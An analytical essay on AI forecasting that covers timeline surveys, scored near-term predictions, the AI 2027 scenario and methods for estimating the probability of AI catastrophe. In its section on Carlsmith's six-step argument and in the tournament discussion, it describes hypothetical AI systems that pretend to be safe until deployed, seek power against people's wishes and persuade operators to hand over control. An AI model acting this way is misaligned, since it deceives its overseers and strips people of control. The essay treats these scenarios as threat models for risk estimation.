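The groups differ, although Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". People who chose to work on AGI expected it soonest, which fits AI Impacts' point about optimists. We can't tell from the data whether any group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future.

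Resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence against a forecast than it seems, because a prediction that AI is twenty years away would sound the same whether it was made in 1960 or exactly twenty years before AI arrives. Armstrong and Sotala's advice to be much less certain about any date still holds after the correction, because it also follows from how widely the predicted dates vary.

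### What researchers expected in surveys

Surveys avoid some of this bias by asking everyone on a list, including people who would never publish a prediction. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people surveyed, 170 answered. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. It didn't happen by 2022, but events given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten, so this tells us very little about the respondents' accuracy.

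The longest series comes from AI Impacts, which asks researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the latest round, gives the dates by which researchers saw a 50% chance:

| Survey | 50% date |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2042 |

The forecast time until the event fell from 45 years in the first survey to 18 years in the last. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, but repeated revisions in one direction are a warning sign, because a forecaster who expects to move the date earlier next year should do so now.

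AI Impacts published the latest survey results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues in 2023, and 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Respondents gave a 50% chance that every task could be automated by 2042, but when the question was about every occupation, that date moved 56 years later, to 2098.

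A single median also hides how widely researchers spread their probabilities. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends summarizing the answers as a range, such as a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### Eighteen months of forecasts that were mostly too slow

More recent forecasts are about specific tests and dates only a year or two ahead, so people can score them. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Todd co-founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours and had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. Some of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. The panel also surveys superforecasters and the public.

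| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a person | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
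| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were the main group to overestimate it. He calls the leaders only a little too optimistic, because what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. If their longer forecasts were off by the same factor, up to three, something a leader expects in two years could take six.

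Three of his own five formal forecasts fell within the range he had given, and two were much too slow. If those were 90% ranges, the chance of two or more misses out of five would be only 8%. For 80% ranges, it would be 26%. The misses suggest that he was overconfident, but five linked questions aren't enough to show it.

He blames two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misread test scores by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a gain of only two points, when on the kind of curve these scores follow, it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts got more accurate after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

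Other forecasters seem to have kept making the first mistake. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR published its result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Todd, AI had already passed three hours, so the survey's starting figure was out of date almost as soon as it opened.

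Some forecasts were accurate. In AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people predicted how AI would do on several tests by the end of 2025, submitting their answers between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results. The medians were almost exactly right on research engineering and on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), but about 13 points too low on simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on cybersecurity. The FrontierMath median was also more accurate than Todd's forecast from August 2025, which was only 32% by the end of 2026.

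Some respondents had help because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Forecasters in these results still tended to expect slower progress than occurred, but it would be an overstatement to say that almost everyone did. The size of their errors depended heavily on the test.

Todd's ranking of the groups is also doubtful. Superforecasters in the April survey expected slightly faster progress than experts did, with AI managing eight-hour tasks by 2028 rather than 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

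### A mathematics problem expected in 2054

The largest forecasting error may be in mathematics. Todd reports that researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. A year earlier, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the answer had been 27 years, or about 2050. So this date moved later, while the date for machines that outperform people at every task moved earlier, from 2047 to 2042.

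Those answers are hard to reconcile. In the researchers' median forecasts, machines would be better and cheaper than every mathematician by 2042, yet would need another 12 years to solve one famous problem. Both forecasts could be right, because a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail to solve a problem that none of them has solved. More likely, people answer each question separately and don't check whether the answers fit together.

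In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether the equations can break down, for instance by producing infinite speeds. A correct proof would not by itself improve weather forecasts.

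Nobody has formally validated the result. Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved the problem and that validation could take several years. The prize rules account for part of that time, because the Clay Institute requires publication and then waits at least two years to see whether mathematicians accept the proof. It is therefore too early to score the forecast. If the proof holds, AI solved the problem 28 years before the researchers' median date.

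The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel an easier version of the question, whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. The median for 2027 was 10%, and Todd's forecast for December 2027 was 7%. If the proof stands, the Brier scores will be 0.81 for the experts and 0.86 for Todd, both close to the worst possible score of 1. Todd calls his forecast "woefully off", and he made the same kind of error on the other mathematics and programming tests.

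Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Many people thought the same. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted such a breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

### How AI 2027 is doing

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI companies automate their own research and build a superintelligence by about the end of 2027. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts and cites the project's estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it describes. That estimate comes from the scenario's own authors, who had to judge how to compare a story with real events.

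If that pace had continued, an event the scenario places in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would have happened between January and November 2028, 33 to 43 months after publication. But earnings were higher than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

A scenario gives no probabilities, so it can't have a Brier score. Todd notes that *AI 2027* described what its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. Someone can think 2027 is the single most likely year and still believe a later date is more likely than not. A scenario that matches events shows that its authors understood the trend, but not that they were well calibrated.

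Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts again in November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If METR is right, they calculate, AI is already speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the scenario. They all now expect that in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down, a company would prefer automated researchers to the best human team. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

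Both grades can be correct, because the first measures how far AI has come and the second how much AI is speeding up further progress. But the second depends on evidence that outsiders can't examine. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company redacted the most important data as proprietary. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. *AI 2027* was written by people who know the field well, but the reliability of a forecast that moves this far after one partly secret report depends on that report.

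### Small economic effects so far

People who predicted small economic effects have done better. Todd writes that, as most forecasters expected, AI has not yet had large effects on GDP and employment. He had also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while.

This success is weaker evidence than it seems, because people with opposite views made the same prediction. Suppose there was a 98% chance of seeing no large effect by late 2026 if AI is a normal technology, and a 90% chance if AI is going to transform the economy within ten years. Someone who initially considered the two views equally likely should now give the first a probability of 0.98/(0.98 + 0.90), or about 52%. A forecast for a date by which the two views predict different outcomes, such as 2032, could help show which view is right.

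Fast progress on tests is evidence against people who expected AI to stall, because they predicted lower scores than the optimists did. But it doesn't refute people who expect a long delay between new abilities and economic effects, and who may never have forecast test scores.

### What a good record on benchmarks is worth

All the test scores, revenues and task lengths above concern AI systems that are not superintelligent. No forecast about what a superintelligence would do to people has been resolved, so nobody has a track record on that question, whether they expect extinction or abundance.

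Someone who correctly forecast AI's 2026 scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) probably understands the trends behind them, which makes their view of when a superintelligence could arrive more credible. The earlier forecaster gave a 40% chance of a superintelligence by 2050 and a 25% chance of catastrophe if somebody builds one. If this forecaster defers to people with better records and raises the first figure to 60%, the overall chance of catastrophe rises from 10% to 15%. The 25% doesn't change, because a benchmark record isn't evidence of how a superintelligence would treat people.

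Even on dates, the record provides less evidence than the number of questions suggests, because most of the recent errors have one cause. Progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast. Someone who always predicts rapid progress would have done well over these 18 months but badly over the twenty years after Simon's 1965 prediction. A standard correction for underestimating the pace of progress would have made Simon's forecasts worse.

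A forecaster can predict a benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Sarma and colleagues write that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years, and that researchers have documented test questions leaking into training data.

Skill at forecasting AI test scores may not carry over to forecasting the consequences of the first superintelligence. According to Armstrong and Sotala's review of research on expert judgment, experts tend to do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback and badly on unique tasks without it. Forecasting next year's test scores has become a repetitive task with quick feedback, and Todd's improvement after 2025 is what such feedback should produce. Forecasting what the first superintelligence would bring is a unique task, and the feedback could arrive too late to help anyone.

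They recommend breaking such problems into parts and practicing on related questions that will get answers. For example, a forecaster could predict how often the next generation of models will disobey instructions in a fixed set of tests, or whether a safeguard will still work on them. A good record on those questions would be more relevant to the 25% than any number of correct forecasts of mathematics scores, although the forecasts would still be about machines that people can test and switch off.

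## Build a probability from steps, precedents and expert opinion

Nobody has a track record of predicting what a superintelligence would do to people, so a figure such as the earlier forecaster's 25% needs other support. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, write that a forecaster can convince a skeptic only by pointing to similar past cases, deriving the number from a theory they both accept, or asking the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. They argue that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI. When they republished the essay in 2026, they added that newer estimates were no more rigorous.

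They don't mind researchers or companies making such forecasts. But they argue that a government that restricts what people can do must justify the restrictions to those people, and that an unexplained 10% estimate doesn't do this. They point out that if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without seeing their evidence.

But a government can't avoid acting on some probability. Suppose a safety rule would cost $50 billion and cut the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The rule is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.5%, because 0.005 × 0.1 × $100 trillion is $50 billion. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it never names a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest looking for policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. Where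 such policies exist, governments don't have to settle on a probability. But Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay objected that if forecasts are so unreliable, the two can't be confident about that either.

### Which past cases to count

Past cases are an excellent guide to coin tosses and a fairly good one to car accidents, for which Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data it uses. Political events are harder to predict from past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could count it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Extinction caused by AI is much less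 like anything in the past. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice matters. When an event has never happened in n cases, a rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace puts its chance of happening in the next case at 1/(n + 2).

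| Past cases | What happened | Starting probability of human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal species in ordinary times | A typical species lasts about a million years | About 0.01% per century |
| 100 important technologies | None caused human extinction | About 1% for the next one |
| 10 technologies that transformed whole economies | None caused human extinction | About 8% for the next one |
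| Animal species that had to compete with humans | Many died out, and others survive because we let them | Perhaps tens of percent |

The two rows about technology use the same history. The forecaster gets eight times the risk simply by counting only the biggest inventions.

People who choose the same precedent can still disagree about what it means. The industrial revolution eventually made most people much richer, but the number of working horses collapsed once engines could do their jobs. The precedent is reassuring only if people would be in the position of the customers who bought the factories' goods rather than the horses that engines replaced, and a forecaster who already knew that would have little need for the precedent.

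The poor record of past predictions of technological doom is less reassuring than it seems. Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, writes that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further, and countries to use them more, than they had by 2021. He also mentions human cloning, which people have avoided mainly for ethical reasons. But a warning can look like a false alarm because people acted on it. And nobody would be left to record a warning of human extinction that came true, so every such warning on record has failed so far, however dangerous the technology was.

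A short record can also make a risk look smaller than it is. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, largely blames incomplete historical data for banks and rating agencies overvaluing mortgage investments before the 2008 crisis.

A forecaster can give each class a weight instead of choosing one. Someone who gives 90% of the weight to the 100 technologies, at 1%, and 10% to animals that competed with humans, at 50%, gets a total of 0.9% + 5%, or 5.9%. Raising the second weight to 30% brings the total to 15.7%, while halving the figure for technologies barely changes either total. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how much a superintelligence would resemble a competing species, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no set of past cases can settle that. But they go too far in saying that precedents are uninformative, because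 giving even 10% of the weight to competing species, at 50%, rules out an estimate as low as one in a million.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Researchers can use theory to estimate the probability of some events that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a huge asteroid impact. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how quickly impacts become rarer with size and extend the pattern to larger asteroids. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers use guesses about the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI would need, but that doesn't help predict whether people would stay in control.

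A forecaster without a theory can still split the question into steps and judge each one. Carlsmith, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, did this for AI systems with three features: they outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand how gaining power would affect those plans. His argument has six steps, all with a deadline of 2070.

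| Step | Probability, given all earlier steps | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than systems that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
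| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth steps reduce the total most. On the third, Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many problems before release. He also expects it to be very difficult to give a machine exactly the right goals, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets. An AI might pretend to be safe until people put it to use, but only if it cares about being put to use and nobody catches it. On the fifth, he notes that $1 trillion of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far less severe than people losing control of the world.

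The 5% is not directly comparable with the earlier forecaster's 25%. The systems Carlsmith considers could fall well short of superintelligence, and the catastrophe he describes could leave everyone alive but powerless. His figure also allows for the possibility that such systems don't become feasible by 2070. If they do, his estimates imply a 7.9% chance of catastrophe, which is his unrounded figure divided by the 65% in the first step.

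Small disagreements about the steps add up quickly. Suppose a reader accepts the last step as it stands but raises each of the other five by ten percentage points. The total becomes

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.12.

Lowering all five probabilities by ten points gives 1.8%. So two people who are both within ten points of Carlsmith on every step can differ almost sevenfold in their totals. When he tried low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he writes that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

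In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. Greater confidence in the first step, that such systems will be feasible, can't explain the whole change, because even certainty about it would raise the product to only 7.9%. He must also have become more worried about a later step, or about dangers outside the chain.

Carlsmith mentions two doubts about the argument as a whole. The scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such detailed visions of the future are generally wrong. He also admits that most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who already worry about AI.

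### Six coin tosses for Donald Trump

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 Nate Silver, who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, put Donald Trump's chances at "Like 2%", according to IVN's *Nate Silver in Reddit AMA Weighs in on Trump, Sanders, Voting Rights* (2015). Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* explains how Silver reached such a figure. He listed six hurdles between Trump and the Republican nomination, such as closer scrutiny from voters and a last attempt by party leaders to stop him. He gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, which multiplies to 0.5^6, or about 1.6%.

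Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove a forecast wrong, but Scientific American points out that Silver's method was flawed because he ignored how the hurdles depend on one another.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that Trump is a strong candidate who clears each hurdle 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that he is a weak one who clears each 40% of the time. Taken alone, every hurdle still looks like a coin toss, since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. But the chance of clearing all six is

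0.2 × 0.9^6 + 0.8 × 0.4^6 = 0.11,

which is seven times as high as six independent coin tosses would suggest. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles is very probably a strong one, so his chance of clearing the sixth is 87%. As late as early January 2016 Silver gave Trump only 12% or 13%, according to Morris. Silver later said the biggest problem was that his team had used no statistical model and had presented "subjective odds" as percentages. There was too little data for a model, because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972.

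Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his account. In it, he says people forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier steps, or they adjust too little because imagining a surprise is much less convincing than seeing one. They overlook other ways to reach the same result. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a skeptic can push any total close to zero by listing enough steps.

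Yudkowsky's worst example was jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work for him. jefftk replies that he did use conditional probabilities. For instance, he considered it unlikely that reviving him as a computer simulation would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would have very cheap computers. He admits that his first version contained so many "other" categories that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

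He still thinks people should break forecasts into steps, and points out that businesses routinely predict sales this way, using the share of people who move from each stage to the next. That is good evidence for the method when somebody has measured the steps. A shop can count how many visitors put something in their basket, but there are no past cases of AI causing $1 trillion of damage from which to estimate how often civilization recovers.

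Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, but it is hard to say whether he adjusted them enough, or even whether he should have raised or lowered them. In the Trump example, each success makes the next more likely. In Carlsmith's argument, damage of $1 trillion would suggest that AI systems are powerful and that safeguards have failed, which makes the next step more likely. But it might also frighten governments into acting, as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors.

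### Adding up the ways to fail

Some of Carlsmith's readers object to treating catastrophe as the outcome that requires many conditions. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* suggests that Carlsmith's estimate is too low because the report focuses on how people might avoid a catastrophe rather than how they could reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. It compares this objection with one from Soares, who thinks it may be more natural to list separate ways things could go wrong.

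Listing the steps needed for a safe future, rather than those needed for a disaster, can change the answer a lot. Suppose a safe future requires that researchers find a way to control very capable AI, that every leading company uses it, that nobody steals an unsafe system, that the method still works on later systems, and that governments keep enforcing it. If each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of a safe future is 0.8^5, or about 33%. As with Silver's argument, there is a risk of padding the list with extra steps, which here would make the forecaster too pessimistic.

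Adding up the chances of separate routes to disaster overstates the total, because it counts twice any future in which two of them happen. Five routes with a 10% chance each add up to 50%, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The total is lower if the routes share a cause. Suppose all five depend on weak computer security, which has a 20% chance, and each then happens half the time, independently of the others. Each route still has a 10% chance, but the total is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5^5), or 19%. If all five always happen together, the total is 10%. Someone who says "there are many ways this could go wrong" therefore has to explain how much the ways overlap.

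In a discussion of an early version, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith grants that multiplying many steps can mislead, but replies that refusing to split up a claim can hide how many things must be true for it to hold.

One way to check whether the probabilities in a chain like his are really conditional is to imagine that reliable newspapers have reported every earlier step, and write down what else you would then believe about the world. If none of the probabilities change, you probably haven't imagined it seriously enough.

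One way to look for missing routes is to suppose that one of the steps fails and ask whether the disaster could still happen. Carlsmith lists several ways it could. Somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive, and a system too limited to meet his definition might still seek power. He would add one or two percentage points for such cases. This implies a chance of only 1% to 2% that such a catastrophe happens anyway if a step fails, and a reader who thinks the list is incomplete can change that number.

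One way to detect padding is to merge some steps and estimate the result afresh. Three steps at 50% give 12.5%, and six give 1.6%. If someone splits each of the three steps into two, the six new steps must average about 71% to leave the total unchanged. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. The match doesn't confirm the original figure, since he deliberately made the two versions agree.

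### Experts who failed to persuade each other

When past cases and theory aren't enough to estimate a probability, a forecaster can ask people with relevant knowledge for their judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. They consider it the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind. For months, AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade each other, earning money if they succeeded.

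| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', and the tournament's report found that "few minds were changed". If the groups had disagreed because each had information the other lacked, months of discussion should have brought them closer. The institute's follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. People who think institutions usually adapt in time, for example, will doubt almost any story of sudden catastrophe, and learning more about neural networks may not change that. Sarma and colleagues describe the same pattern on a smaller scale, among people with similar training who work in the same organizations with the same data.

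Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more, if they had to trust anyone, because earlier research found that trained forecasters outperform specialists. But when the institute later checked the two groups' accuracy, they did about equally well.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the participants' written reasons contained few quantitative models. Some imagined an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Others thought an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or might leave for space and do us no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that these hunches are no more credible than anyone else's.

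That goes a little too far. A hunch about whether people would notice an AI cooling the planet can be better or worse informed. But they are right that the participants had no special evidence about extinction. They also warn that people in a future tournament could stay close to the medians, which are now public. This tournament rewarded people for predicting each other's forecasts, because nobody can wait until 2100 for the results. If the estimates converge next time, it may be because people copied the old numbers.

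Surveys of researchers show even more disagreement. The commentator Richard Hanania discusses a 2022 chart in which experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 anywhere from 0.1% to 100%, with answers spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. He also cites a December 2024 survey, apparently AI Impacts' latest, in which researchers estimated the chance of extinction or a similarly extreme loss of power. The median estimate was 10%, with a quarter of researchers giving 1% or less and a quarter giving 25% or more.

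Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with such numbers. Non-experts have no consensus to defer to, but the estimates are still somewhat informative, since about three quarters of those researchers gave at least 1%. A reader of his article argued that 2% and 17% call for much the same response. That is true of the $50 billion safety rule, which is worth its cost at any probability above 0.5%, but not of a $1 trillion measure with the same benefit, which would need a probability above 10%.

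The people who answer may not be typical. Narayanan and Kapoor think respondents probably overestimate the risk, because people are drawn to AI research by a belief that AI will change the world, and to forecasting by worry about extinction. They also say that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. They leave aside possible reasons for underestimates because, in their view, the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That may be a good principle for lawmaking, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

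Respondents may also assume different precautions. If astronomers were certain to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to stop looking for asteroids. Another reader of Hanania's article suspects that some optimists expect governments to ban or restrict the most dangerous AI. If so, their low estimates would be a poor argument against restrictions. A survey could avoid this problem by asking for two probabilities, one with new restrictions and one without.

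Some forecasters admit that they are guessing. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and a point of no return, after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He gives a 25% chance that it is less than three years, a 50% chance that it is less than ten and a 75% chance that it is less than fifty. He calls these figures "just a hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of the others".

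We can check his ten-year number against his other figures. He thinks the point of no return probably requires either AI that is smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields and widely used, or a much stronger superintelligence. He gives a 75% chance that the first kind of AI arrives within ten years and a 50% chance that AI does half of knowledge work by then, so the chance of both is 37.5% if they are independent. He gives the stronger superintelligence a 50% chance. If the two routes are also independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.625 × 0.5, or 69%. If the same breakthroughs drive everything, the chance is only about 50%, which is the number he gives.

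### Why a good record says little about rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether they exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, but gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree on only one question in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to reliably show which forecaster is better. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would still take about a hundred million.

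Those huge numbers come from mixing rare events with ordinary ones. A test made up only of rare events would quickly show that the cautious forecaster exaggerates. Suppose the test has 1,000 independent questions about events that each have a one-in-a-million chance. The cautious forecaster says 1% every time, and so expects about ten to happen. Most likely none will, and if 1% were right, the chance of that would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

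Contrary to their claim, a habit of exaggerating small risks could be detected by testing a forecaster's judgment on bridge collapses, bank failures and reactor accidents. It is harder to tell whether good judgment on those risks would carry over to AI. Their objection holds there, because superintelligence has no safety record like the long ones we have for bridges and reactors.

They add that the logarithmic score infinitely penalizes a forecast of 0% for an event that happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to choose a number near the top of their range. In a footnote they give the more exact result that the best answer is the average of the range. For someone equally torn between 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the average is 2.8%. This is near the top of the range in orders of magnitude, but it isn't an exaggeration, because such events will happen 2.8% of the time if the forecaster's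 doubts are well founded.

### One number from many opinions

The same question arises when the numbers come from different people. Suppose five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 90%. The mean is 25%, and the median is 10%. A third method uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 90% becomes 9 and 10% becomes 0.11. The geometric mean of the five odds (the fifth root of their product) is 0.080, which is a probability of 7.4%.

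Each method is sensitive to different people:

| Change to the five opinions | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 10% | 7.4% |
| The lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 25% | 10% | 2.0% |
| The highest falls from 90% to 30% | 13% | 10% | 4.2% |

One very confident optimist can pull the geometric mean down to almost zero while barely affecting the mean. The geometric mean can't be used if someone answers 100%, as a few people did in 2022, because the odds are then infinite. The median ignores extreme answers at both ends, which protects it from careless answers but also discards whatever a well-informed outlier knows.

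The choice of average matters for real surveys too. If the answers in the 2022 chart were spread evenly from 0.1% to 100% on its logarithmic scale, their median would be 3.2% and their mean 14.5%, and a newspaper could report either figure as what experts think.

The mean is right if one of the experts has the correct view and nobody knows which. With five equally credible experts, there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 90%, which adds 18 percentage points to the mean. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if the experts are all making noisy estimates from much the same evidence. Another advantage is that if a discovery triples every expert's odds, it also triples the combined odds, which is not true of the mean.

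The choice of how to average estimates can matter a lot. In his contest essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. He argues that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. One reader commented that the essay was far too confident that the geometric mean was the right choice. The reply defended it as a sensible default but accepted that there was a reasonable case for the simple mean.

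Bates's preferred statement can be true while the overall risk is high. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 40% chance that it is 25%. The risk is then probably tiny, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 25%, or about 10%. Someone deciding whether to allow the project needs the 10% figure, because they must decide before anyone knows which of the two risks is the real one.

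## Adjust the probability for what may be wrong with the argument

An estimate built from precedents, steps or expert judgment gives the probability of catastrophe only if the reasoning behind it is sound. In a paper about the safety of particle accelerators, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for model error, the chance that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

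P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The forecaster therefore also needs P(A), their probability that the argument is sound, and P(X | not A), the probability they would give to catastrophe if they learned that the argument was unsound.

Take an argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at 95%. A forecaster who trusts it at 60% and has a fallback of 10% gets

0.95 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.61.

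Now take a reassuring argument that puts the chance at 0.1%. With trust of 90% and the same fallback, the result is

0.001 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.011.

Doubt lowers the alarming estimate by about a third and multiplies the reassuring one by eleven. Each result is a weighted average of the argument's figure and the fallback, so doubt moves an estimate toward the fallback, whether that is higher or lower.

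| Fallback | Alarming argument (95%, trusted at 60%) | Reassuring argument (0.1%, trusted at 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 61% | 1.1% |
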